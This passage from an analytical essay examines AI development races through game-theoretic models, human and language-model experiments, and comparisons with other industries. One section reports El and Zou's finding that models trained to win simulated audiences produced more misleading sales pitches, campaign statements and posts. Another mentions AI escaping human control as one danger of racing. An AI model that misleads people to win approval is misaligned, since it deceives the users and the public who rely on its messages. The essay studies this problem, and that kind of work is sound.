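| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
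| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

At 0.9, both firms would gain from pacing. They can also reach that outcome, unlike the two developers with one safety check, who each chose only once. If one firm speeds up, its rival sees this at once and can start racing immediately. Speeding up would therefore earn a firm 0.345 instead of 0.400, so it keeps to the slower pace.

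The same firms can still end up racing. If one is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race forever, it gets 0.345 by racing from the start and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing. It would slow down only if it expected the rival to slow down too once they were level.

At 1.2, always racing stops being an equilibrium because a firm that is ahead can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, and doing so is now worth losing part of its lead. When the two firms are level, neither can remove the danger alone, since the other would still advance the frontier.

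Faster safety research helps by reducing how much growth the firms give up when they pace. If safety improved at 0.8 of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would drop to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, where racing had been the only equilibrium, pacing would become one too. But racing would remain an equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Koh find that even safety progress close to the maximum speed doesn't eliminate it.

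Pacing also has to start early. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms prefer to wait for safety to catch up only if their capability is less than about 0.06 ahead of it, a distance that a racing firm covers in 0.06 units of time. If the gap is larger, they race because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. The time units don't correspond to calendar time, but if capability is already well ahead of safety, the firms may have missed the point at which they would slow down voluntarily.

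The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 0.4 they are content to race, even though a constant hazard makes eventual disaster certain. They aren't in a Moloch trap, since neither would slow down in exchange for the other doing the same, but outsiders would have good reason to stop them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. Safety in the model also improves at a fixed speed regardless of what firms do, so a firm can't spend more on safety research, and slowing down doesn't deprive researchers of more capable models to study.

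### What rivals can see

AI companies usually use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. During that time, a firm can race unnoticed while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the cheater has a lead that the rival can't close and earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

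At a hazard of 0.9, both firms still get 0.400 from pacing. Their formula gives these payoffs for cheating:

| Time before the rival finds out | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

Pacing therefore stops being an equilibrium once the delay exceeds 0.61, even though both firms would still be better off pacing. A smaller hazard lowers this limit, to about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. If the hazard is at least 1, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay. Racing together is also an equilibrium, so a shorter delay can make pacing possible without ensuring that firms choose it.

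In this model, a firm might gain by letting outsiders inspect its unreleased models, because its rival would then have less reason to fear being cheated. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator in the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 finding that teams take more risks when everyone's capabilities are public. But in their model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can later punish another for cutting safety. In the 2026 model, firms keep observing and responding to each other, so what they learn can deter cheating.

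In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this point about the 2013 model, which they call static. In that paper's own model, two firms can stop developing but can't start again, and only further development is dangerous. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the last firm still developing would want to stop. Because that firm would stop there anyway, its rival can safely stop first. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, each firm fears that its rival would keep gaining on it until the news arrived, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

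Even with perfect observation, competition can lead firms to develop the technology further than a firm without a serious rival would. In one example, a firm whose rival never got started would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43, while two competing firms may continue until it reaches 0.8.

They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster can both be equilibria. More transparency can then make things worse, because with faster detection a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Each is tempted to let the other stop first, and the equilibrium in which both stop immediately disappears. It returns only when detection is fast enough for each firm to expect that the other will respond promptly if it stops.

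So the effect of information depends on whether there is still time to respond to it. During years of development, seeing what a rival is doing can support an agreement. Just before a decisive last step, if there is one, learning that a rival is close may set off the sprint that Tan describes. The effect also depends on what a firm learns. Knowing whether a rival has kept to an agreed pace helps a firm enforce the agreement, while knowing how close that rival is helps it decide how much risk to take. An inspector could in principle report only whether the rival has kept to the pace, though it would probably be hard to describe a model's progress without revealing how capable it is.

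### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out general conditions for cooperation between AI companies. All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. The paper assumes that responsible development takes time and money, and that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Companies have much less reason to race if late entrants do as well as pioneers, as they do in some markets.

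In their account, a company cooperates when doing so has a higher expected value than defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Cooperation is therefore more likely when the company trusts its rival more, when mutual cooperation is worth more, when mutual defection is worth less, when the company would lose less if its rival didn't reciprocate, and when it would gain less by exploiting its rival's restraint.

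We can see how much each matters by returning to the two developers facing a 20% chance of catastrophe and changing one payoff at a time by 50:

| Change | Confidence a developer needs in its rival |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| If neither builds, each gets 50 instead of 0 | 35% |
| Building alone costs it 150 instead of 100 | 35% |
| Holding back alone costs it 210 instead of 260 | 23% |
| If both build, each loses 230 instead of 180 | 23% |

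With these figures, protecting a developer that holds back alone helps more than rewarding both for holding back. But a real change rarely affects only one payoff. If the catastrophe became worse, a developer would lose more in all three cases where somebody builds, including when it held back alone. Raising each of those losses by 50 lowers the confidence needed to 35%, not 23%.

Like Nintil, Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when developers interact repeatedly than one-off games such as this one suggest. But they add that very rapid progress would make development closer to a single round, since a company might fall too far behind to retaliate.

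Repeated dealings also do less to sustain cooperation if companies can't tell what counts as cheating. Safety spending is a matter of degree, agreements can be vague, and a company that doesn't foresee the result of neglecting safety may break an agreement without meaning to. A rival that sees this as betrayal will trust it less, which can lead to further distrust.

### Whether winning is worth the race

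Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a bad bet even for the likely winner. If they are right, cooperation would be easier still. They are mainly responding to the claim that the United States should reach AGI before China because AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else.

They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change two of its payoffs:

| | Both hold back | One races alone | One holds back alone | Both race |
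|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change reflects the dangers of a race. AI might escape human control, but people might also misuse a system that works as intended, or a country about to lose the race might start a war to stop its rival. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend would address only some of these dangers. Racing also makes that work less effective, because tests that reveal a danger are of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models.

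The second change reflects doubts about the prize. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large one is hard to keep because rivals can steal the leader's model, train their own on its answers or sabotage the leader's data centres. AI that improves itself very quickly might open up a large lead, but the leader would also be more likely to lose control of it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs. The first change, which lowers the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, doesn't affect the decision. Each side still does better by racing whatever the other does, so the race is still a prisoner's dilemma, with a worse outcome. Only the doubts about the prize change the game, by making racing alone and holding back together both worth 3. In this table, a state sure of its rival's restraint would have no reason to prefer either racing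 or holding back.

The tables arguably understate the case for a joint pause because they don't count the risk of catastrophe, some of which remains when a state races alone. Counting it would lower that state's payoff below 3 and make a joint pause strictly better. But a state would still race if it expected its rival to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, since a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race, while one that holds back can still negotiate or threaten sabotage.

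The argument applies better to governments than to companies. A company doesn't need lasting domination to profit from a lead, because a few months with the best model may win it customers and investors. Doubts about whether AGI would let anyone dominate the world do little to reduce the appeal of that smaller gain.

### The possibility that developers simply think AI is worth the risk

All of this assumes that developers would prefer a slower race, but they may not. They may think that a catastrophe is unlikely, or that AI will bring cures, longer lives and great wealth soon enough to justify the risk. The people who run these companies would suffer in a catastrophe too, and would share in the benefits even if a rival got there first, so what they judge best for themselves might not differ much from what they would judge best for everyone. On this view, they build quickly because they want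 to, and would continue to even if their competitors disappeared.

Game theorists call a situation deadlock when both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are in deadlock when the hazard is 0.4. Developers in that position would not want an agreement to slow down. Better evidence might change their minds if they are wrong about the risk. If they judge the risk to themselves correctly but ignore the risk to others, making them pay for the harm would be a better remedy.

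The explanation may hold for some developers and not others. Suppose, with the payoffs in the first table, that one developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 20%. The less worried developer builds whatever its rival does. The more worried one would join a pause, but it knows that its rival will build, so it builds too, because it expects −180 from building and −260 from holding back. Their disagreement about the risk draws the cautious developer into a race it would rather avoid. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that a company that underestimates the danger sees less harm in cutting safety, and that cautious companies that expect this have less reason to hold back.

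Executives' statements offer some evidence against pure deadlock. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused as well. "I think so," he said. Amodei said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit a stag hunt, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma in which both would accept enforcement. Nobody was offering them such a pause, however, so neither man gave anything up by answering.

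What developers do would be better evidence, because the explanations predict different behaviour in some circumstances:

| Circumstance | A developer that feels trapped | A developer that thinks the risk is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| It gains a long lead | Uses some of it for more safety work | Keeps going at much the same speed |
| Its rivals credibly slow down | Slows down too, if the game is a stag hunt | Takes the chance to get ahead |
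| New evidence of danger appears | Slows down if it expects others to | Slows down alone if the evidence persuades it |
| A government proposes limits that bind everyone | Supports them even if they delay its own models | Opposes them, or supports only those that spare its own models |

Finding that a developer cut its testing when a rival was about to release a model would be less informative. A trapped developer would do that, but so would one that thought the tests nearly worthless and ran them only when it had time to spare. The cut would show that competition affects safety work, but not that the developer wanted to test for longer. To establish that, we would need to know what it had planned before the rival appeared, what risk its staff estimated in private, or whether it restored the tests once the pressure eased.

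## Experiments with human players and language models

The formal models assume that developers work out what each choice is worth to them and act accordingly. Experimenters can check whether people behave that way because they set the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned the AI race into a game for pairs of paid volunteers. Han also co-wrote the 2019 model in which racers copy whoever is doing well.

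### What each choice pays

Each player runs a company and chooses between Safe and Unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the rival will choose. Safe moves the company forward one step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Players also earn points in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

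The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes the average length nine rounds. Whoever has taken the most steps then wins 100 points, or each player gets 50 if they tie. A winner may suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The risk of a setback is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% that the experimenters set for the pair. Players who tie face the same risk, while a loser faces none and keeps the points they earned in the rounds.

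In a race of exactly nine rounds, a player can expect:

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player is Unsafe once, rival never | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Each is Unsafe once | 59.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Two players who always choose Safe tie, so each gets 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4, while the rival gets 8.6. Even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, this player's chance is only 10%, because only one round in nine was Unsafe, so the player's expected total is about 99.

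At a maximum risk of 10%, both players do better when both are always Unsafe than when both are always Safe, so there is no dilemma. This is the deadlock described earlier, in which neither side wants a joint slowdown. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that joint safety is better for the players only when the maximum risk is above about 13%. At 60% and 90%, the players are in a trap.

Players can also fall into the trap gradually. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, both players know that the race will last nine rounds, and they are level. One player gains by choosing Unsafe in one more round, and the other then does better by matching it. This continues until both choose Unsafe in seven of the nine rounds, and each can expect 19.8 points instead of 59.

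### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round on. Players received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on their points. The 100-point prize was worth another £2.

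The experimenters preregistered two hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race.

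If two players each chose Unsafe in five rounds out of nine (56% of the time) and tied, each could expect about 43 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 32 at 90%. If both had stayed safe, each would have got 59. One would expect a shortfall like this from a Moloch trap, but players choosing at random would also pick Unsafe about half the time, and players who misunderstood the risk might do much the same.

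Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% level after seeing the first results. Players at that level chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small difference that is barely statistically significant. The difference is hard to attribute to the lower risk, because they collected this group's data later and from a different mix of people. About 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

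With their hypotheses unsupported, they looked for other patterns in the choices. They report that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, when they had fallen behind, and if they had chosen Unsafe in the first round. These findings are exploratory, so they are better treated as hypotheses for another experiment than as confirmed results. How well they hold up depends on the statistical model:

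| Factor | Simple model | Model with interactions | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step the player is ahead | 0.065 (not significant) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.207 (p < 0.1) | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

A positive coefficient means the factor is associated with more Unsafe choices. If a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, a coefficient of 0.607 raises that to about 65%, and one of 0.282 raises it to 57%. The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if the factor and the choices were unrelated, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

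The response to the opponent is the best supported of the three findings. It has the same sign in every statistical model and is highly significant in most of them. It is weaker in the preregistered model, which includes a separate underlying rate of Unsafe choices for each pair of players. Players who copy each other would raise that rate together, so this model may underestimate the response.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less robust. The simple model shows the opposite effect, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference could easily be chance. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and it is no longer significant if the model leaves out the first-round choice. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients add up to about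 +0.17, which means that players who were ahead chose Unsafe more often. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so it is difficult to separate the effect of being ahead from a habit of choosing Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows that one choice caused the next. They also built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, reconstructs this model. In the reconstruction, at the model's main settings, Unsafe play falls from 98% when the maximum risk is 60% to 2% when it is 90%. The human players showed no such fall. The model comes closer to their behaviour when its simulated players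 respond only weakly to payoffs and often switch strategy at random. Those settings may describe people playing for a few pounds quite well, but the closer match gives little support to the sharp thresholds that such models produce.

### Why the experiment can't isolate competition

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that policy reduce competitive pressure, but they didn't test whether less pressure would have made players safer. Competition was the same for every player, with one rival and the same prize. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did, so some players may have chosen it mainly for those points rather than to win the race. A comparison group who played alone, or who shared the prize equally however they finished, would have shown how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

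Fernández Domingos and Han cite other experiments that varied the contest itself, in which people often took greater risks when the prize was closer to winner-takes-all or when they had little chance of winning otherwise. They add that the effect depends on details such as the rules and the players' earlier results. These studies support the idea that competition encourages risk-taking, but few of them involve repeated races in which risky moves both speed a player up and raise the risk of later harm.

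A setback in this race also harmed only the winner, who lost their own earnings. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would be more careful if a stranger could get hurt, or less careful because they wouldn't suffer the harm themselves.

Losing was also safe, and at a maximum risk of 90% the loser could even do better than the winner. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds, while the other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the rest. The second player loses by half a step but keeps 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8. In Tan's model, by contrast, a developer that holds back cannot settle for a safe second place.

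The players were members of the public making quick choices for small sums, whereas an AI company has executives, investors and lawyers, and months to reconsider. On the other hand, the instructions labelled the choices SAFE and UNSAFE, which probably made the safer option easier to recognise than it is in a real company. The Future of Life Institute gave Han a grant to study behaviour in such races.

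### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself, and compared 60 sequences of play from each model with the human results. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of choices for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The human average was 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

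It would be easy to read these figures as a ranking of how safe the models are. Pham and colleagues warn against that, and their comprehension checks help explain why. They asked a model 685 questions about the game and marked its answers:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of a race | 37.0% |
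| Working out the state after another move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven, could repeat the rules but usually couldn't follow a race or tell which choice would have the higher payoff. Larger and newer models may well do better, but the study doesn't report the same test for them. We also can't assume that they understood the game because their moves look sensible. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on nearly every turn when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Against a copy of itself, this is close to the play that gives both players the highest payoff, but a model could produce the same pattern by reacting to the size of the number in the instructions.

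Choices also changed with the presentation of the game. When Pham and colleagues supplied the arithmetic for the current round, Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlap. When they presented the same race to Qwen through different stories, its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. In another variation, which labeled the two choices P and Q, the stories affected Qwen's choices only when P meant Safe, although the design didn't fully separate the effect of the letters from other differences between runs. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this part of the study.

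Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, had a much larger effect. It raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. Among the human players, measured willingness to take risks had made almost no difference. The description works as an instruction, so a model's response to it is little evidence of how the model would play without one.

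Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which comes closer to varying competition than anything in the human experiment. As the number of players rose, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, so neither model showed a steady increase. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret. The results come from particular models under particular instructions, so they don't support general claims about how language models behave in a race, or about how the companies that build them behave.

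### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Competition might also affect safety without any developer choosing to cut it. If a company trains a model to win customers, the model could become less honest because dishonest messages sell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

El and Zou had each model write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two messages for each item. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who commented on the messages and voted for the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to produce more messages like the winners. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict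 the audience's comments.

They then compared the trained models with the originals on items that neither had seen in training. To measure dishonesty, they had GPT-4o check each message against its source. These are the results for the models that learned from comments as well as votes:

| Job | Model | Contests won against the original | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
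| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model won more often but also misled more often, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. El and Zou also found more populist language in the campaign statements after training, and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts.

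The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look starker than the table does. It reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, and omits the fall for Llama. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of Llama. Deception rose by 5.7% in the version that gained 6.3 points in sales, while the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. All the gains measure success in contests before an audience, not actual purchases or votes.

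Some of the changes are also small in absolute terms. Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive sales pitches is an increase from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 88 of the 100 messages that El and Zou checked by hand, so a difference of four messages could reflect GPT-4o's errors. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is harder to attribute to such errors.

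The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Misleading sales claims and populist language rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%. But disinformation in the election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 77.4%, compared with 188.6% in the first experiment.

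Human raters tested only the sales gain. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to its result with the simulated audience. This supports the claim that training on simulated customers can make a pitch more persuasive to real ones, but it doesn't show that people reward false claims in particular. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they could not catch a lie. Real customers can read reviews, return a product or stop trusting the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated information and so reduce the problem.

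It's also debatable how much this has to do with competition. The training rewarded whichever of a model's own two messages the audience liked better, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way. Rivals might make the pressure stronger, since a company with an honest model could lose customers to one with a misleading model, but El and Zou didn't compare markets with and without rivals. They do show that a company can end up with a less honest model without deciding to make it so. This is most likely to happen at companies that use models to sell or campaign, which needn't be frontier developers.

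A developer that supplies the models can restrict such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job because of the political content. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### Role-played AI races

Role-playing games include much that the two-player experiment leaves out, such as governments, secrecy and negotiation, but they are less controlled. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising* that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort and choose policies, some of which they can keep secret. A facilitator then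 decides the results.

In these games, the companies generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Teams often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. Several companies frequently reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes almost always required coordination between teams with strong reasons to compete.

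These results fit a Moloch trap, but the game's design makes that outcome likely. The game is partly meant to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, and it starts from conditions that resemble a race. The evidence consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. During play, they judged the results of players' moves, including how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also compared notes throughout, so their impressions aren't independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

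The players weren't typical either. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Their moves were better informed as a result, but many of them would already have known the argument that competition undermines safety. A player who believes that companies neglect safety under pressure may play a company that way. The games are therefore better evidence of how people familiar with AI expect companies to behave than of how companies would behave.

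## Competition and quality in other industries

Economists have compared firms under strong and weak competition in several industries, and found that competition lowers quality in some and raises it in others. A similar study of safety at AI companies would need many developers, some with rivals and some without, and an agreed score for the safety of each one's work. The other industries come much closer to meeting these conditions than frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, all competing with one another, and no agreed score.

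### Races to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this field because its scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on measures such as how well it fits the experimental data. They combined three of these scores into a quality index. The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure, which roughly measures how long the team spent on it. They counted a race whenever a team had deposited a structure but not yet released it when a rival released a structure of the same protein or a very similar one.

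A team often doesn't know whether it has a rival, so the study mainly compared proteins by potential, meaning the citations predicted from what scientists knew about a protein before anyone solved it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

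Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for a protein's size, which predicts difficulty, shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein then looked at structural-genomics groups, whose public funders want them to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they lose less if somebody beats them. If difficulty explained the whole gap, their work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much. Their estimates imply these differences between high-potential and low-potential proteins:

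| | Ordinary labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The last column is their preferred estimate of the effect of competition. It could be too low, because the genomics groups also care somewhat about priority. It could also be wrong if difficulty rises with potential faster for one kind of team than for the other.

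In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some, chosen at random, that a rival was almost certainly working on it, and told the others that nobody was. Scientists who were told of a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six checks. The effect on speed is much larger than the effect on checks, although scientists may not like to admit that they would skip any.

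Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Those teams could at least repair the damage, whereas an AI developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Labs did lower-quality work even though the archive scored its quality, because the rewards went to whoever published first. Publishing safety scores for AI models might therefore change little if customers and investors still gave their money mainly to whichever developer was first.

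### Garages that compete to pass cars

Some customers want a lower standard. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the price of a test. A car's owner usually wants it to pass, but the pollution from a car that should have failed harms everyone nearby. A garage that passes the car is more likely to keep the owner's repair business. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

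*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. It measured competition by the number of other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, which averaged 1.6.

After they adjusted for neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage, each additional station nearby was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. The rise is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so it means that slightly more than one in a hundred of the cars that would have failed passed instead. They estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a rival within two blocks.

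Stations with nearby rivals might pass more cars because they do better repairs rather than because they cheat, so Bennett and colleagues checked which stations showed the effect. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, had no customers to lose, and they didn't pass more cars when other stations were close by. Stations in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

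The most telling comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, which take a lot of driving to complete. This known trick worked better on cars from model years 1996 to 2000, because the rules allowed them two incomplete checks and allowed newer cars only one. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones.

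Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. Older cars also fail more often, which leaves more failures for a lenient garage to overturn. Still, it's hard to see why honest repairs would raise pass rates only for cars that were easier to cheat on.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Garages with more competitors still tended to be more lenient where the test was easy to manipulate, which suggests that the design of a test can matter as much as the threat of punishment.

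Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that Chopra and his co-authors found that carmakers, too, cheated more on emissions where competition was fiercer. They combined emissions data from cars on the road with measures of competition, such as the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. As with the garages, people who had no part in the sale breathed the exhaust.

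### Hospitals where competition saved lives, and where it cost them

In other markets, competition pushes quality up. Shoppers, for example, notice an empty shelf immediately and can go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which supermarkets and new-car dealers kept more stock when they faced more competition, although other studies of factories and retailers found the opposite.

Hospitals are a better comparison for safety, and England tried two kinds of competition. From 2006, the National Health Service let patients choose among hospitals for planned treatment and paid hospitals a fixed price, so they had to compete on quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that deaths from heart attacks fell faster after the reform in areas where patients had many hospitals within reach than in areas where they had few.

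The study used heart-attack deaths to measure quality because these patients need emergency care and rarely pick their hospital, so a hospital can't lower its death rate by attracting healthier ones. This choice is also the study's most disputed feature, because critics doubted that competition for planned operations could save emergency patients. The study argues that heart-attack deaths reflect how well a hospital is run in general, which is plausible but hard to prove.

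An earlier reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts from public purchasers, who could negotiate on price and could see waiting times but not death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition shortened their waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. The hospitals appear to have shortened waits by sacrificing quality that purchasers couldn't see.

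The later reform resembled the market for New York's garages in that prices were fixed and providers competed on quality. In both cases, competition gave customers more of what they wanted. Patients wanted to survive, which the public also wanted, but car owners wanted their cars to pass, which the public didn't want if the cars polluted too much.

### Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

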